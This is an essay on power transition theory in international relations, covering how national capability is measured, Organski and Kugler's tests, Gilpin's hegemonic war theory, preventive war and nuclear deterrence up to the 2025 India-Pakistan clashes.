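# Power transition theory and the danger of shifting capability gaps

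## What power transitions are and why they might lead to war

A power transition is a period in which a rising state catches up with, and perhaps overtakes, the strongest state in an international order. According to power transition theory, major war is most likely during such periods. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out the theory in a 1958 textbook, but the idea is much older. The Greek historian Thucydides attributed the war between Athens and Sparta to the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. Scholars have applied the theory to Britain and Germany before 1914 and to the United States and China today. Since 2025, some writers have also applied it to artificial intelligence, which might change the relative strength of states much faster than industrial growth did.

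The dominant power is the strongest state and the one that has done most to set the rules of the international order. A challenger is a rising state that is, or soon will be, strong enough to contest that position. By convention, the two are at parity when the challenger has between 80% and 120% of the dominant power's capabilities. Preponderance is the opposite of parity and means that one state or coalition is clearly stronger than any rival. Power transition theorists worry about dissatisfied challengers, which want to change the rules or the division of benefits, and do not expect every challenger to fight.

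### Anarchy and power

States deal with one another under anarchy, which in this field means the absence of a world government or other authority above them, not chaos (Defense Priorities, 2024). If a state breaks a treaty, it faces only the consequences that other states are able and willing to impose. Each state therefore has to protect itself, with its own arms or with allies, and has reason to watch how its strength compares with its neighbours'. Promises about the distant future are unreliable under these conditions, because the state that makes one may by then be strong enough to ignore it.

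"Power" is harder to define. Many definitions go back to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who called it the ability of A to get B to do what B otherwise would not. Williams points out in *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook, that this is almost impossible to observe between countries, because we would have to know what B would have done if A had left it alone. Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, notes that power is a capacity, so failing to get one's way does not prove a lack of it. The United States did not achieve its aims in Vietnam, yet few people would call it the weaker side. Kitchen also distinguishes power from the resources it comes from, comparing resources to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf, which can make someone drunk, though how drunk depends on who drinks it and in what company.

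### Two measures that disagree

Researchers who want to test theories of war need a number for every state in every year, and so they count resources anyway, as a stand-in. The most common count is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which the political scientist J. David Singer devised in the 1960s for a research project called the Correlates of War. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers the years 1816 to 2022 and has six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. For each component the project adds up the figures of all states and works out each state's share of the total. The score is the average of the six shares:

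CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

A state with a tenth of the world total in each of the six components would score 0.1. The components have equal weight, so steel matters as much as the military budget. The index counts population twice and omits semiconductors and software.

The main alternative is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Organski proposed a closely related measure, gross national product. Defenders of such measures usually argue that a government in danger can turn money into weapons. One version of GDP converts each currency at market exchange rates. The other values every country's output at common international prices, which raises the figure for poorer countries, where haircuts cost less and soldiers' wages are lower. Economists call this second version GDP at purchasing power parity, which is unrelated to parity between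 rivals.

Whether China has overtaken the United States depends on the measure used. *Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) compares the two countries from 1980 on several scales. China overtook the United States in 1995 on the CINC scale and around 2015 in GDP at purchasing power parity. In GDP at market exchange rates, China was still behind when the paper was written, and it remains behind now. Bursa's *The world's largest economies in 2026* gives International Monetary Fund projections of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China.

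On those figures, China's GDP is about 65% of the American level. At purchasing power parity, Statistics Times (2026), also using the Fund's data, puts China ahead by 11.7 trillion international dollars. An international dollar buys what a US dollar buys in the United States, so American GDP is the same on both scales, and China's is roughly 137% of it. China has therefore not yet entered the range that power transition theorists consider dangerous if GDP is measured the first way, but has already passed through it if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity.

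Fisunoglu and colleagues reject CINC because few people would say China has been far more powerful than the United States since 1995. They also argue that CINC greatly overstates Soviet strength before 1990 because the Soviet government spent so heavily on its military. By GDP at purchasing power parity, the Soviet Union never came close to the United States. These points are reasonable, but they check the index against what experts already believe, a kind of "smell test" that Kitchen objects to. It also matters that one of the four, Jacek Kugler, worked with Organski on power transition theory. The measure they prefer multiplies GDP by an estimate of how well a government can tax and mobilise its people. By this measure, China was approaching parity with the United States around 2019.

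Estimates of when China reached or will reach parity with the United States range from 1995 to the 2040s. *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews 2022) found that Chinese capabilities pass American ones before 2060 in 26 of its scenarios, most often in the early 2040s. The range matters to anyone who thinks war is most likely near parity, because they need to know when parity occurs.

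Kitchen would go further and give up single scores for policy purposes, because ships, money and diplomatic skill have no common unit and do not convert easily into one another. He accepts that totals are a useful baseline for scholars who study the causes of major war. That seems right, since a crude total can distinguish a superpower from a middling state even though it cannot show which of two close rivals is ahead.

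### Size, speed and visibility

People arguing about power often confuse three properties of its distribution: how unequal it is, how fast it is changing, and how well each side can see the change. If a dominant power has a strength of 100, a rival that has stayed at 50 for forty years is far behind, and the capability gap is not changing. A rival at 80 that gains five points a year is much closer, and leaders on both sides can work out that it will catch up in four years. If those gains came from a secret weapons programme, the rival would catch up just as quickly, but the dominant power would keep planning as if the gap were not closing.

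The size and speed of a decline can each matter separately. In his 1987 article *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, the political scientist Levy treats a declining state's motive for war as dependent on its leaders' expectations, including how fast they think their state is losing military strength, how far behind they think it will end up, and how likely they think a later war is. Because these are beliefs, the visibility of a decline also matters. Leaders may respond to an imagined decline as strongly as to a real one, but they have no reason to act on a decline that nobody has noticed.

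Hidden shifts may also be dangerous. A state that has secretly grown stronger may demand more than its rival sees reason to concede, and the two may then enter a crisis disagreeing about who would win. A visible shift avoids that misunderstanding but gives the declining side warning and time to act.

Speed is also harder to measure than size, because it is the difference between two figures and includes the errors of both. In 2014 Nigeria's statisticians revised the basis of their GDP estimates, and the total rose by 89%. Kitchen remarks that no serious scholar would conclude that Nigeria had become almost twice as powerful. The Correlates of War project once found that a typing error had put the number of Russian military personnel in 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about 1 million. Correcting it cut Russia's CINC score from 0.11 to 0.05. Because CINC scores are shares, the scores of existing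 states can also fall when new states join the data set, even if none of them has lost anything.

### Preventive and preemptive war

A power shift can lead to war in two ways. The challenger may attack to change the rules, as Organski expected. Or the declining state may attack first, while its chances are better than they will be later. Scholars call the second kind a preventive war, which Levy defines in *Preventive War* as the use of military force "to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power".

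The political scientist Dale Copeland interprets Japan's decision to fight the United States in 1941 as an example of a state going to war because it expected to decline. Restrictive trade policies, a product of the Depression, threatened to cut Japan off from resources it badly needed. Its leaders expected economic and military decline, and they chose a desperate war immediately over a worse position later.

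In a preemptive war, by contrast, the attacker believes that the other side is about to strike and tries to strike first. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, after Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, although historians still dispute whether Egypt meant to attack.

Preemptive and preventive war differ mostly in timing. The strategist Gray (2007) describes the preemptor as having no real choice because the enemy is already moving, while the preventor chooses war out of fear of what will happen if it waits. Gray adds that the more distant the threat, the more guesswork goes into judging how bad it will be and when it will come. A preventive war therefore rests on a forecast of relative power, and the measures used in such forecasts give dates decades apart for the same overtaking.

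### Is equality or preponderance safer?

Much of the older argument about power and war concerns only how much power states have relative to one another. On one side, balance-of-power theorists expect peace when power is balanced. The term "balance of power" has several meanings, but here it means what Defense Priorities calls equilibrium, a fairly even distribution in which no state can dominate the others. These theorists argue that no state can then count on winning, so each keeps its demands modest. One of them, Arnold Wolfers, thought this restraint on every nation might protect peace better in the long run than the supremacy of even a peace-loving state. Equality has another advantage when there are many states, because they can combine in more ways to block any state that seeks control.

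Preponderance theorists expect war to be less likely when one state is much stronger than the other. Organski reasoned that the stronger state gets what it wants without fighting, while the weaker one would be "plainly foolish" to fight. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, another preponderance theorist, blamed wars on uncertainty about which side is stronger, which is less likely when the gap in power is large.

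Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, explains how both arguments can contain some truth. As a state grows weaker, it becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, which makes war less likely. But its stronger rival knows this and demands more, and the weaker state may resist the larger demand. Organski's argument rests on the first effect and Wolfers's on the second. The verbal argument doesn't show which effect is larger. Powell's bargaining model supports neither school. In the model, the risk of war is lowest when the division of benefits matches the distribution of power, whether that distribution is even or lopsided.

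Statistical tests have not settled the matter either. Williams analyzed the same data in two ways, first looking at which state starts a confrontation and then only at whether a pair of states has one, and found support for a different side each time.

The two schools give governments opposite advice. A government that believes in balance should accept rough equality with its peers and stop any state from pulling far ahead. One that believes in preponderance should try to stay well ahead and, as Williams notes, offer a rising power concessions in proportion to its growth so that it has less to resent.

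Power transitions make the dispute harder to resolve, because one state cannot overtake another without first equaling it. A war that breaks out at that point may be caused by equality, by the speed of the change, or by disagreement about who was ahead. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 suggests that the direction of change can sometimes matter more than the size of the gap. The United States was far stronger, so by Organski's reasoning an attack was plainly foolish, but Japan's leaders thought that waiting would be worse. One war cannot establish a rule, but this one raises the question of whether a gap that is changing fast is more dangerous than one that is wide but steady.

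## Organski's theory and its first test, 1958 to 1981

In his 1958 textbook, *World Politics*, Organski argued that balance-of-power theorists had overlooked industrialisation, the main way modern states become stronger. As Organski and Kugler (1981) explain in *The War Ledger*, first published in 1980, those theorists treated a state's own resources as nearly fixed, so in their view a government that wanted more power had to find allies or break up its rival's alliances. That may be a fair description of eighteenth-century Europe, where economies grew slowly, but an industrialising country can multiply its strength within a lifetime without conquering anyone or signing a treaty.

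### The pyramid and the latecomers

Organski pictured the international order as a pyramid with four levels, as summarised by Chadwick (2002). The dominant power is at the top, and below it are the great powers, which are potential rivals but also help to run the system. Middle powers matter in their own regions but cannot challenge the dominant power, and small powers make up the rest. The levels differ in strength and in how much states benefit from the order. Even a great power benefits less than the dominant power.

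Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, dispute that there has been a dominant state at the top of the pyramid. They argue that no state has been able to arrange the international system to suit itself at the expense of the other major powers for any extended period. The objection is fair for the nineteenth century, when Britain ruled the seas but had a small army and could not dictate to the continent.

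States move up the pyramid because they industrialise at different times. In Organski's account, a country's power depends on the size of its population, the productivity of its economy and the ability of its government to draw on both. He divided growth into three stages. In the first, potential power, a country is still mostly agricultural, and even a huge population gives its government few resources. In the second, transitional growth, it industrialises and its power rises quickly. In the third, power maturity, it is rich and still growing, but more slowly, so countries in the second stage gain on it. *Power Transition*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, compares this to a race in which a runner can lose by slowing down. It also predicts that automation may give mature nations a further burst of power and prolong their lead, before eventually destroying the nation-state.

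In Organski's theory, population limits how far a country can rise. Britain could lead the world with a modest population because it industrialised first, but it was unlikely to stay ahead once larger countries industrialised too. The theory therefore allows unusually specific predictions. Organski named Russia and China as possible successors to the United States when China was very poor.

The order in which countries industrialise also explains why some powerful states are dissatisfied. A latecomer finds that others have already written the rules and divided the benefits. The dominant power and its supporters usually give the newcomer only a small share, but the newcomer thinks its growing strength entitles it to more. Organski therefore expected a major war only when a challenger was both near parity with the dominant power and dissatisfied, since a satisfied state has no reason to fight.

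Organski also expected the weaker side to start the war. Balance-of-power theorists expect the aggressor to be the stronger state, which attacks because it can. In Organski's theory, the dominant power already has most of what it wants, so the state below it has more to gain from fighting. But a challenger that is growing faster than its rival would have better odds if it waited, so the theory needs a further reason for an early attack, such as impatience, overconfidence or fear that growth will stop. The declining side has a more obvious reason to hurry, which later writers emphasized.

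### Twenty cases

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on roughly a century of great-power history. Their archived data, *War Ledger Data, 1870-1974* (2011), link national growth to the outbreak of war. They measured power by gross national product. They concentrated on "contenders", the strongest state and its closest rivals, and sorted pairs of contenders in successive periods by whether the two were roughly equal and whether one was overtaking the other. They counted a pair as equal if the weaker state had at least 80% of the stronger one's product.

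| Relation between the two contenders | No major war | Major war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war fall in the bottom row. Organski and Kugler concluded that the difference in growth rates between the dominant power and its challenger leads to world wars. The middle row shows that equality without overtaking never led to war. Taken at face value, the table suggests that parity is dangerous only when the gap is also changing.

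Twenty cases are too few to support a strong conclusion, however. If the five wars had fallen among the twenty cases at random, all five would have landed in the ten overtakings about 1.6% of the time. But if better economic data moved just one of the wars into another row, the result would be much weaker. Chance alone would put at least four of the five among the overtakings about 15% of the time, which is too often for most researchers to call the result a finding. The cases are also not independent, because each case is a pair of states and a single world war can therefore enter the table more than once.

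Organski and Kugler also did not measure dissatisfaction, which is half of the theory, so their table can't show whether the challengers in the five peaceful overtakings were satisfied, as the theory predicts. Luck, distance or a common enemy would have produced the same five entries. The test supports a narrower claim, that among the strongest states overtaking was necessary for major war but did not always lead to it. Later researchers have tried to measure dissatisfaction and have used many more cases.

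### Fast and slow overtaking

The table puts fast and slow overtakings in the same row. To see how much they can differ, suppose a dominant power of size 100 grows by 2% a year and a challenger of size 40 grows by 6%. After t years, the challenger's size as a fraction of the dominant power's is

r(t) = 0.4 × (1.06 / 1.02)ᵗ

The challenger enters the parity range when r reaches 0.8, which is double its starting value, and leaves it when r reaches 1.2, which is triple. Taking logarithms gives the dates:

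ln 2 / ln(1.06 / 1.02) = 18.0 years

ln 3 / ln(1.06 / 1.02) = 28.6 years

The two states are therefore at parity for about ten and a half years. The same calculation for other growth rates gives these results, with the dominant power still growing at 2%:

| Challenger's growth per year | Years until 80% | Years until 100% | Years until 120% | Length of parity period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
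| 3% | 71.0 | 93.9 | 112.6 | 41.6 |
| 6% | 18.0 | 23.8 | 28.6 | 10.5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 5.4 |

The length of the parity period depends only on the two growth rates. A challenger that started at 20 instead of 40 would enter the parity range later but stay in it for the same number of years.

If parity itself is the danger, a fast overtaking should be safer, because it leaves fewer years in which a crisis can turn into a war. If, for illustration, the chance of war were 2% in each year of parity, the total risk would be about 57% for the challenger growing at 3%, 19% for the one growing at 6%, and 10% for the one growing at 10%.

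But the chance of war in a given year may depend on how fast the challenger grows. Organski thought a rapid rise more dangerous than a slow one because it leaves the dominant power little time to adjust. In the example, the challenger growing at 10% would be as dangerous overall as the one growing at 6% if its yearly risk were about 3.9% instead of 2%. The disagreement is therefore about whether halving the time at parity also doubles the yearly risk, which can't be determined in advance from the theory.

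*Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009) considers how the speed of a transition could affect the risk of war. A slow transition could give two states more years at parity and so more occasions to fight, while a fast one could make leaders feel they must act before their chance passes. Using more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, Fogg found that faster transitions made war more likely. This is useful evidence on speed, although Fogg measures power with the CINC index, and most pairs of states are not competing for dominance.

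The source of growth also affects how sudden a shift can be. Chadwick notes that population is the least volatile of the three components of power and the government's control of resources is the most volatile. A change in the birth rate takes a generation to affect a state's power, but a revolution can take only a few years to change what the state is able to mobilise. In the 1790s, revolutionary France drafted ordinary citizens in huge numbers, while Europe's monarchies still relied on small professional armies.

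### The Phoenix factor

In *The Costs of Major Wars*, Organski and Kugler (1977) found that a great war does not end the race by crippling the loser, because the loser recovers. They followed each country's power over time in 32 cases. Winners and neutrals were only slightly affected. Losers fell well behind at first but made up their losses within 15 to 20 years. By then all the combatants were about where they would have been without a war. Organski and Kugler called this recovery the Phoenix factor.

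American aid cannot fully explain the recovery after 1945, because Britain received more Marshall Plan money than West Germany did and grew more slowly. A better explanation follows from Organski's view of where power comes from. Bombing destroys factories and railways, but a skilled population with a capable government can rebuild them faster than it first built them. A retest, *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict* (2013), fits this explanation. It covered the most severe international and civil wars after 1920 and found that all belligerents made up their population losses. Economic recovery was less even, and was strongest in the most developed countries.

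The finding depends on a guess about how each country would have grown without the war, which Organski and Kugler made by extending its prewar growth trend. That projection is too high if growth would have slowed anyway and too low if it would have sped up. Still, the broad pattern is hard to dispute for Germany, which lost a world war in 1918 and was strong enough to start another 21 years later.

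Defeating an industrial challenger in war may hold it back for less than two decades. Yet West Germany and Japan also recovered after 1945, and neither tried again to overthrow the international order. Growth rates alone do not explain why Germany challenged the order after its first recovery but not after its second.

### War as a correction

*War and Change in World Politics* (Gilpin, 1981), which appeared soon after *The War Ledger*, offers a different theory of great wars that is more helpful here. Gilpin distinguishes the distribution of power from the governance of the international system, which includes its rules, division of territory, economic arrangements and hierarchy of prestige. After a great war the two roughly match, since the winners have just written the rules. Power then shifts as states grow at different rates, while the rules stay largely the same.

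Gilpin explains what follows in terms of costs and benefits. The dominant power's position becomes more expensive to defend relative to its resources. Changing the system costs the rising state less, so it tries to change more of it. The dominant power can try to close the gap by raising more resources, through taxes or innovation, or by reducing its commitments. If it fails, the usual outcome is what Gilpin calls a hegemonic war, which draws in nearly every state and decides who will govern the system. His examples include the war between Athens and Sparta, the Thirty Years' War, the Napoleonic wars and the two world wars.

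In this account, war serves to bring the rules back into line with power. Losers may recover their strength, as Organski and Kugler found, but they do so within an order that someone else designed. After 1945 the United States also remade the political systems of West Germany and Japan, which may explain why their recovery did not revive their old ambitions. After 1918, by contrast, the victors imposed terms that Germany resented and then failed to keep Germany too weak to resist them.

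Gilpin and Organski agree that uneven growth is the underlying cause of the danger, but they disagree about when it arises. Organski's theory requires the challenger to be near parity with the dominant power. Gilpin's requires a mismatch between a state's power and its privileges, which can arise much earlier. A state with 60% of the dominant power's strength and a tenth of its privileges has far more to complain about than one with equal strength and equal privileges. Powell's bargaining model gives a similar result.

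Gilpin's account also gives speed a clearer role, because rules change through negotiation, which takes time. The faster power shifts, the further the rules can fall behind. In an example Gilpin takes from the historian E. H. Carr, Germany could not enforce its demands for changes to the peace settlement in the 1920s, and Britain and France had little incentive to grant them. By the time Germany could enforce them, concessions looked like weakness and encouraged it to ask for more. There may be only a short period in which a challenger is strong enough to be taken seriously but would still accept moderate concessions. Rapid growth would shorten that period, although Gilpin does not measure it.

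The account's weakness is that it is difficult to test. Gilpin presents it as a plausible interpretation of history and acknowledges that he has not tested it as a set of hypotheses. A mismatch between power and privilege is easy to see once a great war has broken out, but Gilpin offers no way to measure how large a mismatch must be before war becomes likely, or to count the large ones that have passed without a war.

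### Britain and the United States

The best-known peaceful transition is the one from Britain to the United States. By most estimates, American output passed British output in the 1870s and was more than double it by 1914. The two countries did not fight each other at any point during the parity period.

Organski's explanation is that the United States was satisfied. It had grown rich within the British order, selling its crops and borrowing capital in London, while the British navy kept the seas open. The two countries shared a language and broadly similar political ideas. When Americans took over leadership of the order, they kept much of it. But Germany wanted colonies and a standing that Britain and France were unwilling to give it.

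This sounds convincing in hindsight, but an observer in the 1890s could reasonably have seen the United States as a dissatisfied challenger. It had high tariffs in a trading system that Britain wanted to keep open, and it was building a modern navy. In 1895 it demanded that Britain submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, and people on both sides of the Atlantic talked of war.

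Britain gave way, and Gilpin describes a settlement that met American wishes and accepted American primacy in the Caribbean. He explains it more by Britain's problems than by American attitudes. Britain faced rivals on every continent and could not resist them all. It came to see the German battle fleet as the most urgent threat because the fleet endangered Britain's own security. Britain therefore settled with its other rivals, making an alliance with Japan in 1902 and agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. On this reading, the United States became satisfied partly because Britain made concessions to it, and Britain did so because Germany was the closer threat.

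If so, satisfaction depends partly on how the dominant power behaves, and observers cannot treat it as a fixed trait of the challenger. This also makes satisfaction harder to use in predictions. A researcher who infers satisfaction from the absence of war will find that every peaceful transition involved a satisfied challenger, and the theory can never be wrong. To avoid this, researchers have to decide what counts as evidence of dissatisfaction before looking at the outcome. Later researchers have used signs such as alliances and unusual military build-ups. These are improvements, but a state may also arm out of fear, and alliances reveal little about a country that has few of them, as the United States did in the 1890s.

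How much Britain conceded is also doubtful. Gilpin distinguishes changes within an international system, such as a new border or sphere of influence, from a change of the system itself. Britain gave up its primacy in the Caribbean before 1914 but kept its leadership of the wider order. That leadership passed to the United States only after Britain had exhausted itself in two world wars against Germany, and in the twenty years between those wars no state really led. Gilpin knew of no case in which a dominant power willingly handed over its leadership to a rising state to avoid a war.

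## Nuclear weapons and great-power restraint since 1945

In the wars that Organski and Gilpin studied, a state with a large enough advantage in soldiers and industry could defeat its rival and survive to benefit from the victory. Many scholars think nuclear weapons ended that possibility. If they are right, a challenger could overtake the dominant power today without giving either side much reason to fight.

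### Why a second strike matters

The argument that nuclear weapons restrain great powers depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Governments get it by hiding weapons in submarines, moving them around on trucks or building more than an enemy could hit at once. When both sides have it, the weaker one can destroy the stronger one's cities even while losing the war on the ground, so military superiority is no longer enough to conquer a rival.

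A power shift matters much less when both states can retaliate with nuclear weapons. If the dominant power's economy doubles, its rival needs no more warheads than before to threaten its cities. Waltz (1990), in *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities*, called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" that offers security at reasonable cost. A country that relies on nuclear retaliation only needs enough weapons to retaliate, and doesn't have to keep up with its enemy's arsenal as it would with tanks. A declining state also has less to fear from the future because, although it may lose markets and influence, its rival still won't be able to invade. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a state with massive economic and conventional military advantages could not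 safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

Crises between nuclear powers still happen. A government would struggle to convince a rival that it would deliberately start a nuclear war over a distant city, because retaliation would destroy its own country. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that it can instead threaten to let events get out of hand, for instance by putting its forces on alert or sending ships to enforce a blockade. Each side then tests how much risk of war the other will accept.

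Suppose the prize is worth S to a state, a nuclear war would cost it C, and backing down leaves it with nothing. If standing firm carries a probability p of nuclear war and otherwise wins the prize, the state gains on average from standing firm as long as

(1 − p) × S > p × C, or p < S / (S + C)

If nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm to each side, a defender that values the disputed territory at 50 units will accept up to a 4.8% risk of war, while a challenger that values it at 10 will accept only 1%. These limits don't depend on the size of either side's army, so the challenger would still back down first even if it doubled its forces.

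Robert Jervis, a leading theorist of the nuclear revolution, concluded that nuclear superiority beyond a secure second strike gives a state very little advantage. Evidence from past crises partly supports him. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, re-examined the claim that the side with the stronger nuclear arsenal tends to win crises and did not find enough evidence for it. They did find that having an assured second strike was associated with winning, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions because there have been so few nuclear crises.

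### Attacks considered and not made

A new nuclear power needs time after its first test to develop a second-strike capability. *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (Kugler and Zagare 1990) summarises a formal model by Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito in which each state has a level of expected damage above which it will not start a war. In this model, mutual deterrence is stable once each side can inflict that much damage on the other. Intriligator and Brito thought the superpowers reached this point around 1974. For a period before then, only the stronger side could deter the other, and that side had an opportunity to attack and a reason to do so soon. Great powers considered using such an opportunity at least three times.

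The United States had the only atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. Some American officers and officials wanted to fight before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and President Truman's government disowned the speech. NSC 68, a policy paper for Truman, had already rejected preventive war that April, partly on moral grounds and partly because an atomic attack probably would not have forced a surrender. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe. President Eisenhower raised the question privately in 1953, but by early 1955 his government had ruled out preventive war as policy. Fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain American restraint in the early years, because Soviet nuclear retaliation was impossible before 1949 and for several years afterwards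 Soviet bombers could have reached most American cities only on one-way flights.

China was even less able to retaliate in 1963 and 1964, because it had no nuclear weapons yet. President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help stop China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. State Department analysts then concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance in Asia much and that bombing would only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

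The Soviet Union considered attacking China in 1969. In March Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol on an island in the Ussuri River, and the two armies fought there again that month. In August a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had some bombers and medium-range missiles, so nuclear retaliation was possible but far from certain. The crisis eased after the Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September and border talks opened in October. Soviet leaders may have held back because they feared a surviving Chinese bomb or an endless land war, or because China had agreed to talk. They may also have been bluffing. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later wrote that the United States would have supported China. Kugler and Zagare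 doubt that the prospect of American support deterred the Soviet Union, since many strategists questioned whether America would risk nuclear war even for its NATO allies.

Both superpowers expected a nuclear-armed China to be dangerous. According to the political science website Good Authority, they saw Mao as aggressive and fanatical, but Chinese foreign policy arguably became more accepting of the status quo after China acquired the bomb. Governments have since attacked the nuclear programmes of much weaker states, but no great power has attacked another's.

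### The power transition dissent

Power transition theorists did not accept that nuclear weapons had changed the causes of war. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) pointed out that deterrence ought to work best against a country that cannot hit back. Yet the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, before it had the bomb, and China attacked American troops in Korea in 1950. Kugler and his colleagues also asked why the Soviet Union gave way in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 while the United States, facing the same danger, kept pushing.

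Schelling's account can answer both points. A nuclear threat over Berlin or Korea was hard to believe because the stakes for Americans were modest, and in Cuba the two sides may have valued what was at stake differently. But an analyst who infers how much each side cared from which one backed down can explain any result this way. The Berlin and Korea cases show that a nuclear monopoly did not stop limited challenges, but not that a state would risk invading a nuclear power's homeland.

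Kugler and Zagare made the dissent from deterrence theory more precise. They define nuclear parity as mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other. They argue that parity leaves both war and peace possible, whereas deterrence theorists consider it the safest arrangement. Their reason is that leaders still care about what they would gain or lose relative to their rivals, however destructive the war would be. In their model, war at parity requires a dissatisfied state whose leaders will take large risks and an opponent that is not risk-averse, since a risk-averse opponent would give way. They thought this combination rare, because most leaders are cautious and transitions had occupied less than 5% of the previous hundred years. They also worried about the years just after an overtaking, when a dissatisfied challenger would be the stronger side.

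American fears of a "missile gap" and Soviet opposition to Ronald Reagan's plan for missile defences have been cited as evidence that leaders care about small advantages. This evidence is weak, because a government may spend heavily to avoid falling behind without being willing to fight over the difference. Deterrence theorists would also expect the Soviet Union to fear missile defences, since a good enough defence would take away its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

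The more basic reply is that losses on this scale leave almost nothing worth the risk. In the formula above, as C grows, the risk a state should accept falls towards zero. But this holds only if leaders recognise the danger, and the dissenters have a stronger case on that point. Kugler and Zagare treat a risk-taking leader as one who overrates his own side's position. Such a leader may believe that a first strike would succeed, or that the other side will surely back down. A larger and better-hidden arsenal makes that mistake less likely but cannot rule it out.

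The dissenters also struggle to explain why some attacks did not happen. In their model, a satisfied dominant power has little reason to attack, which fits American restraint towards the Soviet Union. But the officers who wanted war in 1950 were satisfied with America's position at the time and feared losing it. Soviet restraint towards China in 1969 is even harder to explain. Kugler and Zagare argue that deterrence theorists cannot call the Soviet Union a satisfied power and must attribute the peace to luck. Yet the dissenters' model implies that a dissatisfied state with an overwhelming advantage should impose its will. China did agree to talks under threat, but it kept its nuclear weapons.

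### The stability-instability paradox

Nuclear weapons might prevent large wars and still encourage small ones. The political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested in 1965 that if both sides feel sure a conflict will not turn nuclear, they have less reason to avoid a conventional fight. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. It reflects a conflict in Thomas Schelling's work. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that he wanted both a stable nuclear balance and the ability to coerce. These aims conflict because a threat to risk nuclear war frightens people less when they feel safer from it.

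*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war is much less likely when one side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, because any border fight might set off a nuclear attack. A government that makes its arsenal more secure may therefore reduce the danger of nuclear war but increase the danger of conventional war. Jervis doubted that the increase in conventional danger was large, because a challenger could never be sure that a small war would stay under control.

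Nuclear states have fought each other several times. The Ussuri clashes fit the stability-instability paradox poorly, because China's small arsenal was vulnerable and the nuclear balance was not stable. Scholars discuss the Kargil conflict most. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control in Kashmir and occupied mountain positions above an Indian supply road. More than a thousand people died. India drove the Pakistanis back but kept its own troops on its side of the line, despite having the stronger army.

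Specialists disagree about why India showed restraint, and *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) compares two of their explanations. S. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks world opinion could not have held back an angry country before an election and credits Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith conclude that the available evidence cannot settle the question.

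Powell's 2015 model of nuclear crises explains Kargil differently from Snyder. In it, a state that uses more force is more likely to win if the war stays limited, but it also raises the chance of nuclear escalation. India could not safely use its full strength, so Pakistan could start a small war that India's army would otherwise have deterred. Snyder expected small wars because escalation is unlikely, whereas Powell attributes them to a real danger of escalation. Kargil seems to fit both accounts, so it is poor evidence for either.

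In April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India responded in May with missile strikes on sites in Pakistan that it linked to militants, and four days of air combat, drone attacks and strikes on air bases followed before a ceasefire. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026) places the conflict in a series that goes back to 1947 and includes three wars before either country was openly a nuclear power. The two countries have not fought a war like that of 1971, when Pakistan lost its eastern half, since the 1998 nuclear tests, but India's strikes in 2025 went much deeper into Pakistan than anything it did in 1999.

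### Counting wars between nuclear states

Researchers have also tested the effect of nuclear weapons using data on all pairs of states. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, Rauchhaus (2009) found that war is much less likely when both states have nuclear weapons and more likely when only one does. He also found that nuclear states take more risks in smaller disputes with each other, as the stability-instability paradox predicts.

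Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, dispute both results for nuclear pairs. They note that earlier work implied such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, an implausibly large effect for any political cause. Using methods they consider more suitable, they found no significant difference in war or in lower-level conflict. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more wars, apparently because states expand their interests after getting the bomb. The increase in low-level conflict may not hold either, since *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* found it much less robust after allowing for differences between pairs.

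The raw numbers explain much of the disagreement. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, gives the counts from Rauchhaus's data, in which each observation is one pair of states in one year:

| Pair of states | Years without war | Years with war |
|---|---|---|
| Both nuclear | 805 | 0 |
| All others | 454,752 | 62 |

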